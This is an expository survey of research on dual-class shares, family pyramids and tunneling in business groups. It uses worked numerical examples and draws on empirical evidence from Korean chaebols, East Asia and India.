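Ferreira, Ornelas and Turner (2013) consider a closely held company with two large shareholders in *Unbundling Ownership and Control*. Suppose Hanna runs the company and owns 40 percent, and Karim owns the rest. It would earn $100,000 a year under her and $150,000 under him, but each knows only their own figure. If Karim has to buy Hanna's shares to take control, she has a reason to exaggerate what they are worth under her management, and he has a reason to understate what the company would earn under him. They may fail to agree on a price even though both would gain from the change.

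Control could instead move without the shares. Hanna and Karim each state the profit they could produce, and whoever states the higher figure runs the company. No money changes hands. Hanna receives 40 percent of the profit either way, which is $40,000 a year if she runs the company and $60,000 if Karim does. If she exaggerates and keeps control, she loses $20,000 a year. If either of them understates, the company may end up with the worse manager. Both therefore do best by stating their true figures.

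The simple exchange of control works because neither shareholder has to buy or sell shares. But a manager with very few shares may divert profits, so Ferreira and colleagues require whoever has control to own at least a fraction s of the company. With that requirement, the exchange works only if both shareholders already own at least s. Otherwise shares have to change hands, and they again have an incentive to misstate the shares' value.

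Their solution divides the shares differently for each outcome. If the outsider wins control, he gets only the minimum stake s, and the departing insider gets the rest plus a cash settlement. If the insider keeps control, she usually ends up with more shares than she had before, which makes an able insider more willing to take part. The solution can still fail if the insider starts with too many shares. In an example where abilities are spread evenly between a minimum and a maximum and a controller must own at least half the shares, the better manager can always take control only if the insider began with no more than about 79 percent. If a controller must own more than two-thirds, no starting stake makes this possible.

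This theory accounts for private benefits only through the minimum stake. If Hanna also valued running the company at $25,000 a year, she would get $65,000 in money and enjoyment from managing it herself, and would prefer that to $60,000 under Karim's management. He could compensate her, but they would have to agree on what the job is worth to her, which only she knows. Ferreira and colleagues caution against applying their results to hostile takeovers, since their model describes a negotiated deal.

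In a sample of closely held companies that adopted dual-class shares, takeovers became substantially more likely when insiders reduced their cash-flow rights but kept their votes. The share structure may not have caused the takeovers, because an owner who already planned to leave may have sold part of her stake first.

*Security-Voting Structure and Bidder Screening* (At, Burkart and Lee, 2011) reaches a similar conclusion for companies with many small shareholders. Each shareholder can keep their shares and benefit from any improvement a bidder makes, so they will not sell for less than they expect the shares to be worth after the takeover. They cannot tell how good a particular bidder is, so all bidders have to offer the same price, based on the average improvement. Bidders who would improve the company only modestly have to overpay, and some stay away.

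For example, suppose a company has 1,000 shares, and two equally likely types of bidder would make them worth $100 or $140 each. If both types bid, the price is $120, so the weaker bidder overpays by $20 a share, or $20,000 for all the shares. If his private benefits are $15,000 after the expenses of the bid, he does not bid. If half the shares have no votes, he needs to buy only the other 500 and overpays by $10,000, so he goes ahead. When weaker bidders take part, shareholders also expect a lower price, which can bring in still more bidders.

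However, non-voting shares also attract bidders who would make the company worse. At and colleagues therefore find that companies with good managers should have fewer non-voting shares than companies with poor managers. Their basic result assumes that bidders who create more value enjoy larger private benefits. If they enjoy smaller ones, making bidders buy more of the shares can encourage takeovers.

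This model of a takeover bid assumes that most of the votes are widely held, although At and colleagues argue that the same reasoning applies to other sales where the buyer knows more than the owners about the company's value. In an American dual-class sample they cite, insiders lacked a majority of the votes in about a third of the observations. At Northbank, Hanna has nearly 56 percent of the votes, so a bidder could win only by persuading her to sell. Having fewer shares to agree a price on might help, but that does little to answer Bebchuk and colleagues, who were writing about controllers whom nobody can remove without their consent.

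Adams and Ferreira (2026) find in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* that, over the ten years after an American company goes public, its chief executive can expect to spend 6.24 years in the job if the company has dual-class shares and 6.53 years if it does not. The difference is not statistically significant, which counts against the idea that extra votes keep chief executives in office, though a founder can hand over the job and keep the votes.

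Separating votes from cash-flow rights can also help someone who would run the company badly win control. Adams and Ferreira describe a model in which rivals can buy votes without shares. Such a contestant can buy votes cheaply, because a vote on its own gives its holder no part of the loss from bad management.

The favourable theories share a limit, which is that the new controller may own too little of the company. In the most extreme version, a bidder offers shareholders one non-voting share for each voting share. The shareholders keep all their cash-flow rights, so nobody has to agree on what those are worth, and control passes easily to the better manager. But if that manager owns only 2 percent, he will then sacrifice up to $49 of the company's value for each dollar of private benefit. Ferreira and colleagues allow for this danger by requiring a minimum stake s, but they take its size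 as given, so their theory cannot determine how much equity a new controller needs.

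## Why do families build pyramids?

The traditional answer is that a pyramid lets a family control many companies with little money. Berle and Means explained American pyramids this way in 1932. But pyramids are more common than non-voting shares in most countries, even though a family that only wants to keep the votes could sell non-voting shares to the public.

Almeida and Wolfenzon (2006), in *A Theory of Pyramidal Ownership and Family Business Groups*, proposed a financial reason for building pyramids, rather than one based on votes. They were partly responding to evidence that many families do not need a pyramid to keep control. Italian law, for example, lets a company issue half its capital as non-voting shares, so a family with half of the voting shares controls four units of capital for each unit it owns. In a study the paper cites, the Berlusconi group's ratio was 3.66, which non-voting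 shares alone could have achieved, and Pirelli's was 1.95, slightly less than an owner gets by holding half of an ordinary company. The De Benedetti and Agnelli groups had much higher ratios, at 10.33 and 8.86.

A German study similarly found that in 69 percent of the pyramid companies in its sample, the controlling shareholder could have had as much control by holding shares directly. In Chile, controlling shareholders had a claim on an average of 57 percent of the cash flow of their pyramid companies, more than they needed for control.

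### Using the first company's cash

Suppose Hanna owns half of Northbank, which has $100,000 in cash. She wants to open a marina that costs $100,000 and will return $110,000. Once it is running, she can divert $40,000 to herself, for instance by renting it her pier at an inflated price, which leaves $70,000 for the marina's shareholders.

If Northbank pays for the marina, Hanna gives up her half of the cash, or $50,000. She gets back the diverted $40,000 and half of the remaining $70,000, a total of $75,000. Northbank's other shareholders also put in $50,000, but they get back only $35,000.

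She could instead have Northbank pay out its cash as a dividend, put her own $50,000 into the marina, and raise the other $50,000 by selling non-voting shares in it. The new investors know that she will divert $40,000, so they demand a claim to $50,000 of the remaining $70,000. Hanna gets the other $20,000 and the diverted $40,000, a total of $60,000.

The marina makes a profit of $10,000 either way. If Hanna finances it directly, she keeps all of that profit, because the new investors break even. If Northbank pays, she gains $25,000, including $15,000 from Northbank's other shareholders. New investors can refuse to buy at a bad price, but Northbank's shareholders have already invested and cannot stop her from spending their money.

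The table shows how the result changes with the marina's return and the amount Hanna can divert. If nobody builds the marina, Hanna and the other shareholders each have $50,000.

| Marina returns | Hanna can divert | Hanna gets if Northbank pays | Northbank's other shareholders get | Hanna gets if she finances it directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $110,000 | $5,000 | $57,500 | $52,500 | $60,000 |
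| $110,000 | $40,000 | $75,000 | $35,000 | $60,000 |
| $110,000 | $70,000 | $90,000 | $20,000 | Cannot raise the money |
| $95,000 | $40,000 | $67,500 | $27,500 | $45,000 |

In general, let C be the first company's cash, α the family's share of that company, I the cost of the new venture, R its return and D the amount the family diverts. Direct financing gives the family

αC + R − I,

and the pyramid gives it

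αC + R − I + (1 − α)[I − (R − D)].

The last term is the loss to the first company's outside investors. The family prefers the pyramid when this loss is positive, which happens whenever the undiverted payoff, R − D, is less than the cost. If the undiverted payoff exceeds the cost, as it does when Hanna can divert only $5,000, the family would rather own the venture directly than share a good investment. The theory predicts that families will use pyramids for expensive or unprofitable ventures, and in countries where the law does little to stop diversion.

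When Hanna can divert $70,000, the pyramid is the only way to build the marina. New investors would pay at most $40,000 for all the marina's shares, so even with her own $50,000 she would be $10,000 short. Northbank has the full $100,000 available.

The marina that returns $95,000 destroys $5,000 of value. Hanna would not build it with her own money, since she would end up with $45,000 instead of $50,000. Through Northbank she gets $67,500, so she goes ahead. With half of Northbank's shares, she would build any marina that returned more than $60,000. Almeida and Wolfenzon's basic model includes only ventures that return more than they cost, but they find the same kind of waste in an extension where the family chooses how much to invest. Such waste is most likely when the first company has a lot of spare cash.

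If Northbank owns all of the marina, the marina is an ordinary subsidiary. A pyramid also has outside investors at the lower level. Suppose the marina costs $107,000, and Northbank sells a tenth of the marina's shares to the public to raise the missing $7,000. If Hanna can again divert $40,000 of a $110,000 return, she has a claim on 45 percent of the undiverted payoff. If she had financed the marina directly, she would have needed $57,000 from new investors and kept less than 19 percent.

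The pyramid therefore leaves her with a larger stake than direct ownership would, whereas the traditional account assumes the opposite. In a fuller version of the model, diversion wastes some of the money, so a family with a larger stake diverts less. Researchers would still find more diversion in pyramids than in companies that families own directly, because families choose pyramids for ventures that outside investors are reluctant to finance. Diversion from those ventures would be even worse under direct ownership.

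### What investors should pay for the first company

Investors who expect Hanna to divert $40,000 from a marina returning $110,000 should pay $35,000 for half of Northbank, which is half of the $70,000 that will be left, instead of $50,000, half of its current cash. Hanna therefore receives $15,000 less when she sells them their shares, which cancels what she later takes from them. Over both stages, she gains only the marina's $10,000 profit.

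If investors expect the marina that returns $95,000, they will pay $27,500 for the shares. Hanna later gets another $67,500, for a total of $95,000, so she bears the whole $5,000 loss. She would have done better to promise never to build it. But once she has sold the shares, she gains by building it, so investors have no reason to believe the promise unless a contract or the company's charter enforces it.

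Even a family that could make a binding promise not to build a pyramid might not want to. The marina from which Hanna can divert $70,000 is a worthwhile investment that only Northbank's cash can pay for, and a ban on pyramids would prevent it. Almeida and Wolfenzon show that a family may therefore prefer to keep the option of building a pyramid and accept a lower price for its first company's shares.

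The argument requires investors to have a lot of foresight. Italy's Pesenti family set up the cement company Italcementi in 1865 and began to acquire the other companies in its pyramid in 1945. Almeida and Wolfenzon themselves think it unlikely that the shareholders of 1865 foresaw these acquisitions.

### Which companies go where?

Korea is a good place to test the theory because the largest chaebols must report who owns every company in the group, including the unlisted ones. In *The structure and formation of business groups*, Almeida, Park and colleagues (2011) studied 1,085 companies in 47 groups between 1998 and 2004. They measured each company's distance from the family, which is 1 if the family holds its shares directly and 2 if it holds them through one other company. Where several chains led to the same company, they averaged the distances, weighting each by the cash the family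 would receive through that chain.

Companies further from the family were less profitable. This fits the theory, but it could also mean that families had taken money out of them. Almeida and colleagues therefore looked at the profits of 163 companies in the year before they joined a group. Those with lower profits ended up further from the family, by about 0.18 steps for a 12-percentage-point difference in profit relative to assets. Leaving out 16 companies that had previously belonged to another chaebol did not change the result.

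Families were also more likely to put a company in a pyramid when they had paid a high price for it relative to the book value of its equity. Almeida and colleagues treat a high price as a sign of a poor investment. A high price could instead reflect good prospects, but the pattern held, with weaker statistical support, when they compared companies within the same industry and group. The theory also predicts that companies with fewer assets usable as collateral will go into pyramids, but they found little firm evidence of this.

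If pyramids caused the low profits, a company's profits should fall after it joined one. Almeida and colleagues found no fall in profits or dividends by the following year. They concluded that low profits may explain why a company is in a pyramid, rather than the other way round. But signs of tunneling may take more than a year to appear, so this test is weaker than the one based on earlier profits.

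The company that pays for new ventures should also sell at a discount, because investors expect it to pay for more of them. Almeida and colleagues measured the discount using Tobin's q, a company's market value divided by the book value of its assets. Central companies, which hold the group's main stakes in other companies, had a q about 9 percent lower than other listed companies in the groups. The discount was 9.2 percent for central companies that had recently made large acquisitions and 5.5 percent for those that had not. This difference is stronger evidence than the overall discount, because holding companies often trade at a discount for other reasons.

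SK Corporation, a Korean oil refiner, was an extreme case. At the end of 2003 its shares were worth $2.9 billion, although its stakes in two listed affiliates alone were worth $4.4 billion. After allowing for SK's debts, the market valued its own business at about 68 percent of book value. An activist fund, Sovereign, had bought 15 percent of the shares that year and was threatening a takeover. A year later the market valued the business at 92 percent of book value, perhaps because investors thought Sovereign would prevent some of the group's expansion.

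### Evidence from other countries

*Family Business Groups around the World* (Masulis, Pham and Zein, 2011) examined 28,635 listed companies in 45 countries, using ownership data mainly from 2002. It identified 951 family groups. About two-thirds were pyramids, and in the rest the family held every company directly.

Family groups, and pyramids in particular, were more common in countries with low savings, little institutional money to invest in shares, or unstable politics. This supports the idea that pyramids help to finance new companies. But the strength of investor protection had no significant relationship with how common these groups were, which fits poorly with Almeida and Wolfenzon's argument that poor protection causes the shortage of outside money. Masulis and colleagues suggest that poor protection may still matter indirectly, by reducing the supply of capital.

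Companies at the bottom of pyramids were younger and riskier than those at the top. They also invested more and had a higher Tobin's q, even though the family had a smaller claim on their cash flow. If a low α were the main influence on value, they should have been worth less. Masulis and colleagues think the parent's money explains the higher investment and value. It saves the new company from raising expensive outside capital, at the expense of the parent's other shareholders. Group companies with dual-class shares or cross-holdings, which bring in little or no new money, were worth less than other group companies. These comparisons come from a single year, so they cannot show that a company's place in the pyramid changed its value.

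In *Pyramidal ownership and the creation of new firms*, Bena and Ortiz-Molina (2013) studied companies at their founding. They found that parent companies funded those that needed large investments but could not promise outside investors enough of their future cash flow to raise the money. The pattern appeared in many countries and was not limited to business groups. In *Why Do Family Business Groups Expand by Creating New Public Firms*, Masulis, Pham and Zein (2017) found that groups in 44 countries also used their own money to develop projects that were hard to finance, and later sold shares in them to the public.

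### Do groups replace missing markets and courts?

Another explanation for business groups is that they do work that banks, stock markets and courts do elsewhere. If banks will not lend to an unknown company, the group can fund it with money from its other companies, an arrangement economists call an internal capital market. If courts are slow to enforce contracts, a supplier may trust a group company because the family has a reputation to protect across all its businesses. *Business Groups in Emerging Markets* (Khanna and Yafeh, 2007) reviewed the evidence for such explanations and concluded that groups arise in response to different economic conditions, and that some benefit society while others harm it.

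A group can also support its weaker members. If the marina has a bad season, Northbank might lend it $20,000 without interest. Northbank's outside investors lose the interest, while the marina's other investors gain from its survival. The arrangement works like insurance if the marina would do the same for Northbank. In a study cited by Almeida and colleagues, Gopalan, Nanda and Seru found little evidence of tunneling in loans within Indian groups and concluded that the groups used the loans to help financially weaker companies.

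Evidence on whether group membership makes companies more successful is mixed. In India, group companies were more profitable than others, but Khanna and Yafeh did not find this consistently across 12 emerging markets. In the sample of 45 countries, group companies paid higher dividends than comparable independent companies and were followed by more analysts, as one would expect if families were protecting their reputations. But the group companies also had lower profits and a lower Tobin's q. This does not show that membership harmed them, because companies may join groups when they cannot raise money alone.

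Masulis and colleagues also checked whether groups were more common where good business schools or bank credit were scarce, and found no significant relationship with either. *Crises as Opportunities for Growth* gives the missing-markets view more support. It finds that groups can use financial crises to gain a lasting advantage over competitors, but only in emerging markets, where those competitors chronically struggle to raise money.

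This view overlaps with Almeida and Wolfenzon's theory, since a family's cash is most valuable where outside money is scarce. But their theory gives less reason to welcome the resulting groups. Suppose a competitor with no money of his own could make $120,000 from the marina, compared with Hanna's $110,000. If he could divert the same proportion as Hanna, who can take $40,000 of her $110,000, he could promise investors only about $76,000, which is less than the marina costs. Hanna builds it because she controls Northbank's cash, even though he would have run it better. In the model, groups that exist for this reason are always pyramids. A family that has a group because it manages companies better than anyone else might instead own them all directly.

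The explanations also differ on how expansion affects the first company's outside investors. If groups mainly make up for missing markets, these investors can share in the benefits when the group expands. In Almeida and Wolfenzon's theory, they lose money each time the family adds a company to the pyramid. Researchers could test this by checking whether the first company's share price falls when it announces a new venture, but Almeida and Wolfenzon knew of no direct test of this kind. The results would also be hard to interpret, because the price would not fall if investors had already expected the venture when they bought their shares.

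Loans within groups offer another way to tell insurance from tunneling. A family that is insuring its companies should send money to whichever one is in trouble, even if it owns little of that company, whereas a family that is tunneling should send money towards the companies in which its own share of the cash flow is largest.

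## Do outside investors lose when votes exceed ownership?

When a family moves money into the companies where it owns the largest stakes, its other companies become worth less to their outside investors. If investors notice, shares should be cheaper in companies where the controller has many votes but a small claim on the cash flow.

### Share prices in East Asia

Claessens, Djankov and colleagues (2002), in *Disentangling the Incentive and Entrenchment Effects of Large Shareholdings*, tested this on 1996 data from 1,301 listed companies in eight East Asian economies. They compared the market value of each company's assets with their book value, and traced each company's largest shareholder through chains of ownership, using the weakest-link rule for votes.

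Among companies similar in industry, size, age and growth, each additional 10 percentage points of cash-flow rights was associated with a market-to-book ratio 0.073 higher, and each 10 points by which votes exceeded cash-flow rights with a ratio 0.103 lower. The average ratio was about 1.4, so these are differences in value of roughly 5 and 7 percent.

Most of the discount came from companies with large wedges. Among companies with a wedge, the median was 15 percentage points. Those above the median were worth about 9 percent less than those below it, and smaller wedges had no clear effect. The wedge was associated with lower values in all eight economies, but the association was statistically significant only in Hong Kong, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand. Pyramids, cross-holdings and dual-class shares were each associated with lower values too, but none was significant by itself, and only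 43 companies had dual-class shares.

Results differ across samples, as Adams and Ferreira show in their earlier survey. In a 2002 study of 539 large companies in 27 wealthy economies, La Porta and colleagues also found higher values where the controller had more of the cash flow, but no significant relationship between value and the wedge. In 1,433 companies from 18 emerging markets, Lins found that managers' cash-flow rights made no difference to value, but companies that managers controlled through pyramids were worth about 6 percent less, and about 12 percent less in countries that protected investors poorly. In Belgium, when one company announced a share sale that created a new cross-holding with another, both companies' share prices rose.

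### The crisis of 1997

A low share price does not show that a controller has taken anything, because the company may have been badly run from the start. A crisis allows a better test, since it changes the controller's incentives while the ownership structure stays the same.

Suppose Hanna can divert a dollar from Northbank and keep 30 cents after expenses and legal risk. If Northbank can turn that dollar into two, her one-fifth share is worth 40 cents, so she leaves the dollar in the company. If the dollar stays a dollar, as it may in a slump, her share is worth only 20 cents, so she diverts the dollar.

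Lemmon and Lins (2003), in *Ownership Structure, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value*, examined 800 companies in eight East Asian countries during the crisis that began in July 1997. Shares of companies whose managers had a lot of control, and more control than cash-flow rights, returned 10 to 20 percentage points less than those of other companies. A working-paper version found no such difference in performance before the crisis, even though the same gaps between votes and cash-flow rights already existed.

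This is better evidence than a low valuation, because the shares of a company that had always been badly run would already have been cheap in 1996. The working paper also adjusted for country, industry and risk, but companies in pyramids could still have been more exposed to the crisis in ways these adjustments missed. Share returns also don't show whether controllers took money or investors merely feared that they would.

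### Following profits through Indian groups

Bertrand, Mehta and Mullainathan (2002), in *Ferreting Out Tunneling*, looked directly for profit being moved between companies under the same control. Suppose Hanna owns 20 percent of Northbank and 80 percent of a cannery. In a good year for ferries, other ferry companies' return on assets rises from 10 to 12 percent. Northbank has $5 million of assets, so its profit should rise by $100,000. If its profit rises by only $70,000, and the cannery reports an extra $20,000 in an ordinary year for canning, some of Northbank's profit has probably moved to the cannery.

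A good year for canning should not have the same effect on Northbank, because moving $100 from the cannery to Northbank would cost Hanna $80 and return only $20 to her. This asymmetry helps distinguish tunneling from insurance within the group.

Bertrand and colleagues applied this reasoning to about 18,600 annual reports from Indian companies between 1989 and 1999. To predict each company's profit, they multiplied its assets by the average return on assets of the other companies in its industry. They then compared changes in predicted profit with changes in reported profit. They did not know each family's exact stake, so they used the percentage of shares held by directors, who are usually the family's relatives and friends.

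| What tunneling predicts | What happened when predicted profit rose by one rupee |
|---|---|
| Group companies report less of their own gains | Reported profit rose by 1.05 rupees in independent companies and about 0.75 in group companies |
| The shortfall is largest where the family owns least | Each additional percentage point of directors' ownership raised a group company's reported gain by about 0.03 rupees |
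| Gains appear elsewhere in the group | Each other company in the group gained about 0.011 rupees |
| These gains come from companies where the family owns little | Other companies gained 0.016 rupees if directors' ownership was low where the profit arose, and nothing if it was high |
| They go to companies where the family owns most | The company with the highest directors' ownership gained 0.020 rupees and the others 0.012 |

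The average company in the sample belonged to a group of about fifteen, so the small gains added up to roughly 61 percent of the missing money. The rest may have been wasted or have gone to private companies outside the data. The evidence on where the money went is the weakest part, because the difference between 0.020 and 0.012 is not statistically significant.

The shortfall appeared in non-operating items, including bad debts, interest and one-off gains and losses, rather than in operating profit, which Bertrand and colleagues defined as sales minus materials, energy and wages. They concluded that Indian groups were not moving much money by overcharging one another for goods.

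### A second look at the Indian evidence

*A Reexamination of Tunneling and Business Groups* (Siegel and Choudhury, 2012) found several faults in this work. At the time, the database dropped companies that had failed, so the sample contained only survivors. After the failed companies were restored and others added, there were over 47,000 observations for the same years.

The earlier calculation had also treated each year's figures for a company as independent evidence, although a company with unusual profits one year is likely to have them the next. Siegel and Choudhury corrected for this, using data up to 2008. In their version of the original model, the estimated shortfall in group companies rose only from 0.289 to 0.295 rupees, but its standard error, a measure of imprecision, rose from 0.015 to 0.295. The true figure could plausibly be anything from a shortfall of almost 0.9 rupees to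 a surplus of almost 0.3.

The correction therefore makes the original finding much less certain, but does not show that the shortfall is zero. When Siegel and Choudhury also controlled for debt and exports, the shortfall grew to 0.435 rupees, about twice its standard error and on the edge of statistical significance. Once they controlled for each company's type of business, it fell to 0.230 rupees and was clearly not significant.

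Siegel and Choudhury made that last adjustment because Indian group companies tend to manufacture goods, while independent companies more often resell goods that others have made. When demand rises, a manufacturer spends more on power, repairs and advertising, so less of the extra revenue becomes profit. They compare two coal companies in West Bengal. In 2004, profit before depreciation, interest and tax was 47 percent of sales at the independent company and 4 percent at the group company. The independent company made a single product and spent almost nothing on energy, while the group company made a range of chemicals and spent 7 percent of its sales on energy. The energy bill explains only a small part of the gap, so the case illustrates a difference between the businesses but does not rule out tunneling.

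Different costs could also explain why the shortfall seemed to lie outside operating profit. Bertrand and colleagues calculated operating profit by subtracting only materials, energy and wages from sales, so repairs and advertising fell outside it. Siegel and Choudhury found that repairs, advertising and provisions for bad debts all rose faster in group companies after a good year for the industry. They count the provisions as a normal cost of doing more business, but a loan to a sister company that nobody expects to be repaid could produce the same entry in the accounts. They acknowledge that groups could be hiding tunneling among their costs, but consider ordinary business costs a simpler and more likely explanation.

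Costs alone would not explain why profits appeared in sister companies. The two papers contradict each other on this point, because Siegel and Choudhury found no systematic response to good years elsewhere in the group. Their results on directors' ownership also had the opposite sign, but those results rest on only 1,717 observations of group companies because many companies had never disclosed who owned them. The Indian evidence is now inconclusive, though it once looked like the best proof that groups tunnel.

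### What a vote costs

If control brings private benefits, investors should pay more for a share with more votes. The voting premium measures how much more. Suppose Northbank's five-vote shares traded at $11.20 and its one-vote shares at $10, with equal dividends. The premium would be 12 percent, or 30 cents for each of the four extra votes.

A small shareholder cannot use those votes to extract private benefits, but might sell them to somebody who can. If a rival would pay $3 a vote in a contest for control, and investors see a 10 percent chance of a contest, a vote is worth 30 cents. The premium therefore depends on how likely a contest is and how much a controller can take. At Northbank, Hanna has nearly 56 percent of the votes, so nobody can outvote her. Extra votes might be worth almost nothing to other shareholders, however much she takes.

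Nenova (2003), in *The value of corporate voting rights and control*, compared 661 dual-class companies in 18 countries in 1997. She adjusted for the chance of a takeover, the cost of holding a large block, and differences in dividends and ease of trading. McGraw Hill's *Voting Rights* lists the voting premium she found as 36.4 percent in Mexico, 29.4 percent in Italy and 28.1 percent in France, but only 2 percent in the United States and 1 percent in Sweden. In Finland it was minus 5 percent.

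A negative value for a vote makes little sense, because nobody has to use one. Bigelli and Croci argue that a measure with a negative average for a whole country must reflect something besides the value of a vote. Investors may value non-voting shares more highly, for instance, if those shares pay higher dividends. The choice of measure matters a great deal in Italy, where the average value of a vote is 20.35 percent by the simple difference in price, 1.30 percent by Nenova's method and 45.58 percent by the method Bigelli and Croci prefer.

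Dyck and Zingales's 14 percent average avoids this problem because it comes from actual sales of controlling blocks, but it covers only companies whose controllers were willing to sell.

Levit, Malenko and Maug (2026) warn that a voting premium need not measure conflict with outside investors. A shareholder who wants to replace a weak manager, for example, might pay extra for votes, and every other shareholder would gain if the new manager did better. A high premium shows that somebody values the votes, but it doesn't show that the controller is taking money from the other shareholders.

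### Too many votes or too little ownership?

Suppose two controllers each have half the votes in their companies, but one has rights to 10 percent of the cash flow and the other to 40 percent. The wedge between votes and cash-flow rights is 40 percentage points at the first company and 10 at the second. If the first company is worth less, researchers who look only at the wedge will conclude that excess votes reduce value, even though both controllers have the same share of the votes and only their cash-flow rights differ.

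Adams and Ferreira conclude that much of the apparent harm in the early studies came from differences in cash-flow rights rather than votes. This is consistent with the theory, in which a low α makes a secure controller careless with other people's money. But if low ownership is the problem, taking away a controller's extra votes might only replace her with a professional manager who owns even less.

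Claessens and colleagues included cash-flow rights separately, so this objection applies less to them. However, their calculation assumes that each additional point of ownership has the same effect on value. Adams and Ferreira point out in their earlier survey that if the first few points matter more than later ones, the wedge could reflect that difference. Differences between countries could also distort the result, because a country with weak investor protection may have both lower share prices and wider gaps between votes and cash-flow rights.

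Endogeneity is harder to deal with. A founder with many good projects needs to raise money cheaply and may give up extra votes to reassure investors. One with few good projects has less reason to. The second founder's company will have a lower market value and a wider wedge, even if the wedge does no harm. Claessens and colleagues thought reverse causality unlikely, since owners rarely change their structures in response to share prices. Adams and Ferreira reply that valuations also persist, so a company's prospects when it first sold shares could explain both its structure and its low value years later.

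To get around this, researchers look for a variable that affects a company's value only through its ownership structure. Lins used company size, among other variables, but size can affect value directly, so it does not isolate the effect of ownership. Comparing the same company over time is more convincing, although Swedish estimates made this way still depend on which variables are included. The 2008 survey found that few studies had dealt with the problem convincingly, and that results for one measure of the wedge often failed to hold for another. In 2026, Adams and Ferreira still described the evidence on dual-class shares and company value as inconclusive.

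### A discount is not always a loss

Outside investors may not lose from extra votes, even if those votes lower share prices. Suppose Northbank would be worth $10 million if Hanna took no private benefits. Investors expect her to divert $1 million to herself and waste another $500,000 on projects such as her favourite route. They therefore value all the shares at $8.5 million and pay $6.8 million for their four-fifths instead of $8 million. If Hanna does what they expect, they earn a normal return.

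A researcher studying share prices would find a 15 percent discount at Northbank. But two-thirds of that discount is money Hanna receives, and only the wasted $500,000 is lost. As with the unprofitable marina, Hanna bears that loss herself, because she sold the shares for less.

Outside investors lose if a controller takes more than they expected when they bought their shares. If a change in the law lets Hanna divert another $500,000, existing investors lose $400,000, while later buyers pay a lower price. Returns during the Asian crisis are therefore better evidence of investors' losses than 1996 valuations are. Even those returns are not conclusive, because investors might have accepted the risk of a bad crisis in exchange for higher returns in normal years.

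DeAngelo and DeAngelo argued in 1985 that such structures are voluntary bargains, in which founders accept a lower price for the shares they sell in exchange for private benefits. If the arrangement later becomes wasteful, the two sides can renegotiate. At Northbank, switching to one share, one vote would raise the value of the public's shares by $1.2 million if it ended all diversion and waste. Hanna would lose $1 million in private benefits and gain $300,000 on her own shares, so any payment to her between $700,000 and $1.2 million would leave both sides better off. A study of 84 Israeli companies that merged their share classes found that holders of the superior shares received compensation in proportion to the votes they gave up.

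The argument depends on investors knowing what they are buying. Bertrand and colleagues suggest three reasons why people might hold shares in groups that tunnel. They may not know in which companies the family has the smallest stake. They may have bought shares in an independent company that a group later took over, and lost money when the price fell. Or the group may bring benefits that make up for the tunneling, such as political contacts in a heavily regulated economy.

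Comparisons of listed companies also leave out worthwhile projects that outside investors refuse to finance, like the marina from which Hanna could divert $70,000. Banning extra votes could also prevent some investment, because some founders would rather keep their companies private than risk losing control.

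## How do Korean families control chaebol groups?

Listed companies in Korea generally cannot issue shares with extra votes, so chaebol families get most of their votes from other companies in the group, through pyramids and loops of shareholdings.

### The parts of a chaebol

Korean families directly own only a small share of the chaebol groups they control. The Korea Fair Trade Commission, the country's competition authority, collects ownership data from every business group with assets of at least 5 trillion won (roughly $3.5 billion). *대기업 순환출자 고리·자기주식 비중 감소…소유-지배 괴리는 여전해* (서, 2026) reports the commission's 2026 figures, which include 89 groups headed by an individual. On average, the families directly own 3.5 percent of the shares in these groups' companies, and affiliates own 55.5 percent. Insiders own 61.4 percent in total, including shares held by executives and foundations and the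 companies' holdings of their own shares.

Some of the affiliates are insurers, which invest money they will eventually owe to policyholders. Samsung Life Insurance, for example, owns about 8 percent of Samsung Electronics. Foundations can help a family in a similar way. A family that donates shares to a foundation gives up the dividends, but its relatives or associates may sit on the board that votes the shares. Asia Business Daily's *Group Control with 3.5% Ownership by Family Heads* (2024) describes control through foundations and financial companies as a growing trend.

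Treasury shares are shares that a company has bought back and kept. They have no votes, so a company can use its own money to raise a family's share of the votes by buying shares from other investors. Suppose Northbank has 1,000 ordinary shares, of which Hanna owns 200 and outside investors own 800. If Northbank buys back 200 of the outside investors' shares, Hanna's share of the votes rises from 20 to 25 percent.

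Northbank then splits into a holding company and an operating company, and every shareholder gets the same number of shares in both. Until recently, the holding company could receive 200 new voting shares in the operating company in return for the treasury shares. If Hanna controlled the holding company, she would have 40 percent of the votes in the operating company without buying a share.

Hyundai Motor Group still has a loop of shareholdings among three large companies. In the mid-2020s the parts maker Hyundai Mobis owned roughly 22 percent of Hyundai Motor, which owned about 34 percent of Kia, which owned about 18 percent of Mobis. The Chung family also held shares in all three.

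| Company | Chung family's direct stake | Stake of the previous company in the loop | Votes from both | Family's share of the cash flow (α) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Motor | 8% | 22% (Mobis) | 30% | 10% |
| Kia | 2% | 34% (Hyundai Motor) | 36% | 5% |
| Mobis | 8% | 18% (Kia) | 26% | 9% |

The last column uses the same method as the example of the two ferry companies. At Kia, the family owns 2 percent directly and about a tenth of Hyundai Motor's 34 percent stake.

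Kia's stake in Mobis closes the loop. Without it, the family would control only its own 8 percent of Mobis and the small stakes held by two other affiliates. Control of Mobis matters because Mobis casts the largest block of votes at Hyundai Motor. All three totals are below half the votes, so the family's control is less secure than Hanna's. In 2018 the group proposed a restructuring that would have ended its loops, but withdrew it after the activist fund Elliott and advisers to institutional investors opposed the terms.

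### What the official figures measure

The gap between 3.5 and 61.4 percent is a poor measure of the wedge. Suppose Hanna owned 40 percent of Northbank, which owned all of ten subsidiaries, each the same size as Northbank. She would directly own 3.6 percent of the shares across the eleven companies, and insiders would hold 94.5 percent. Yet she would be entitled to 40 percent of every company's profits, and no outside investor would own shares in the subsidiaries.

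A group with many subsidiaries therefore tends to have a low family stake by this measure. SK had the lowest in 2025, at 0.38 percent, according to Asia Business Daily's *13 Major Conglomerates, Including Hanwha and Eugene, Pledge 'Share-Based Compensation' to Owner* (2025). SK had 198 affiliates. The official figures show that families rely on affiliates for their votes, but calculating α requires tracing every ownership chain, as in the Hyundai table.

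The count of loops is even more misleading. The Commission found 1,435 circular shareholdings in 2025 and 233 in 2026, but the entire decline came from the food group Sajo, whose loops fell from 1,426 to 220. The total for all other groups rose from 9 to 13. KG and Taekwang each dissolved their last two loops, but eight appeared elsewhere, probably in groups that the Commission had only just begun to count.

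A few companies can form hundreds of loops, because each route back to the starting company counts separately. If every company in a set owned shares in every other, three companies would form two loops, five would form 74 and seven would form 2,344. Selling one of the 42 stakes among those seven companies would remove 325 loops. Hyundai has only four loops, but they help the family control the country's largest carmaker. All four include Mobis's stake in Hyundai Motor, so selling that stake would break them all.

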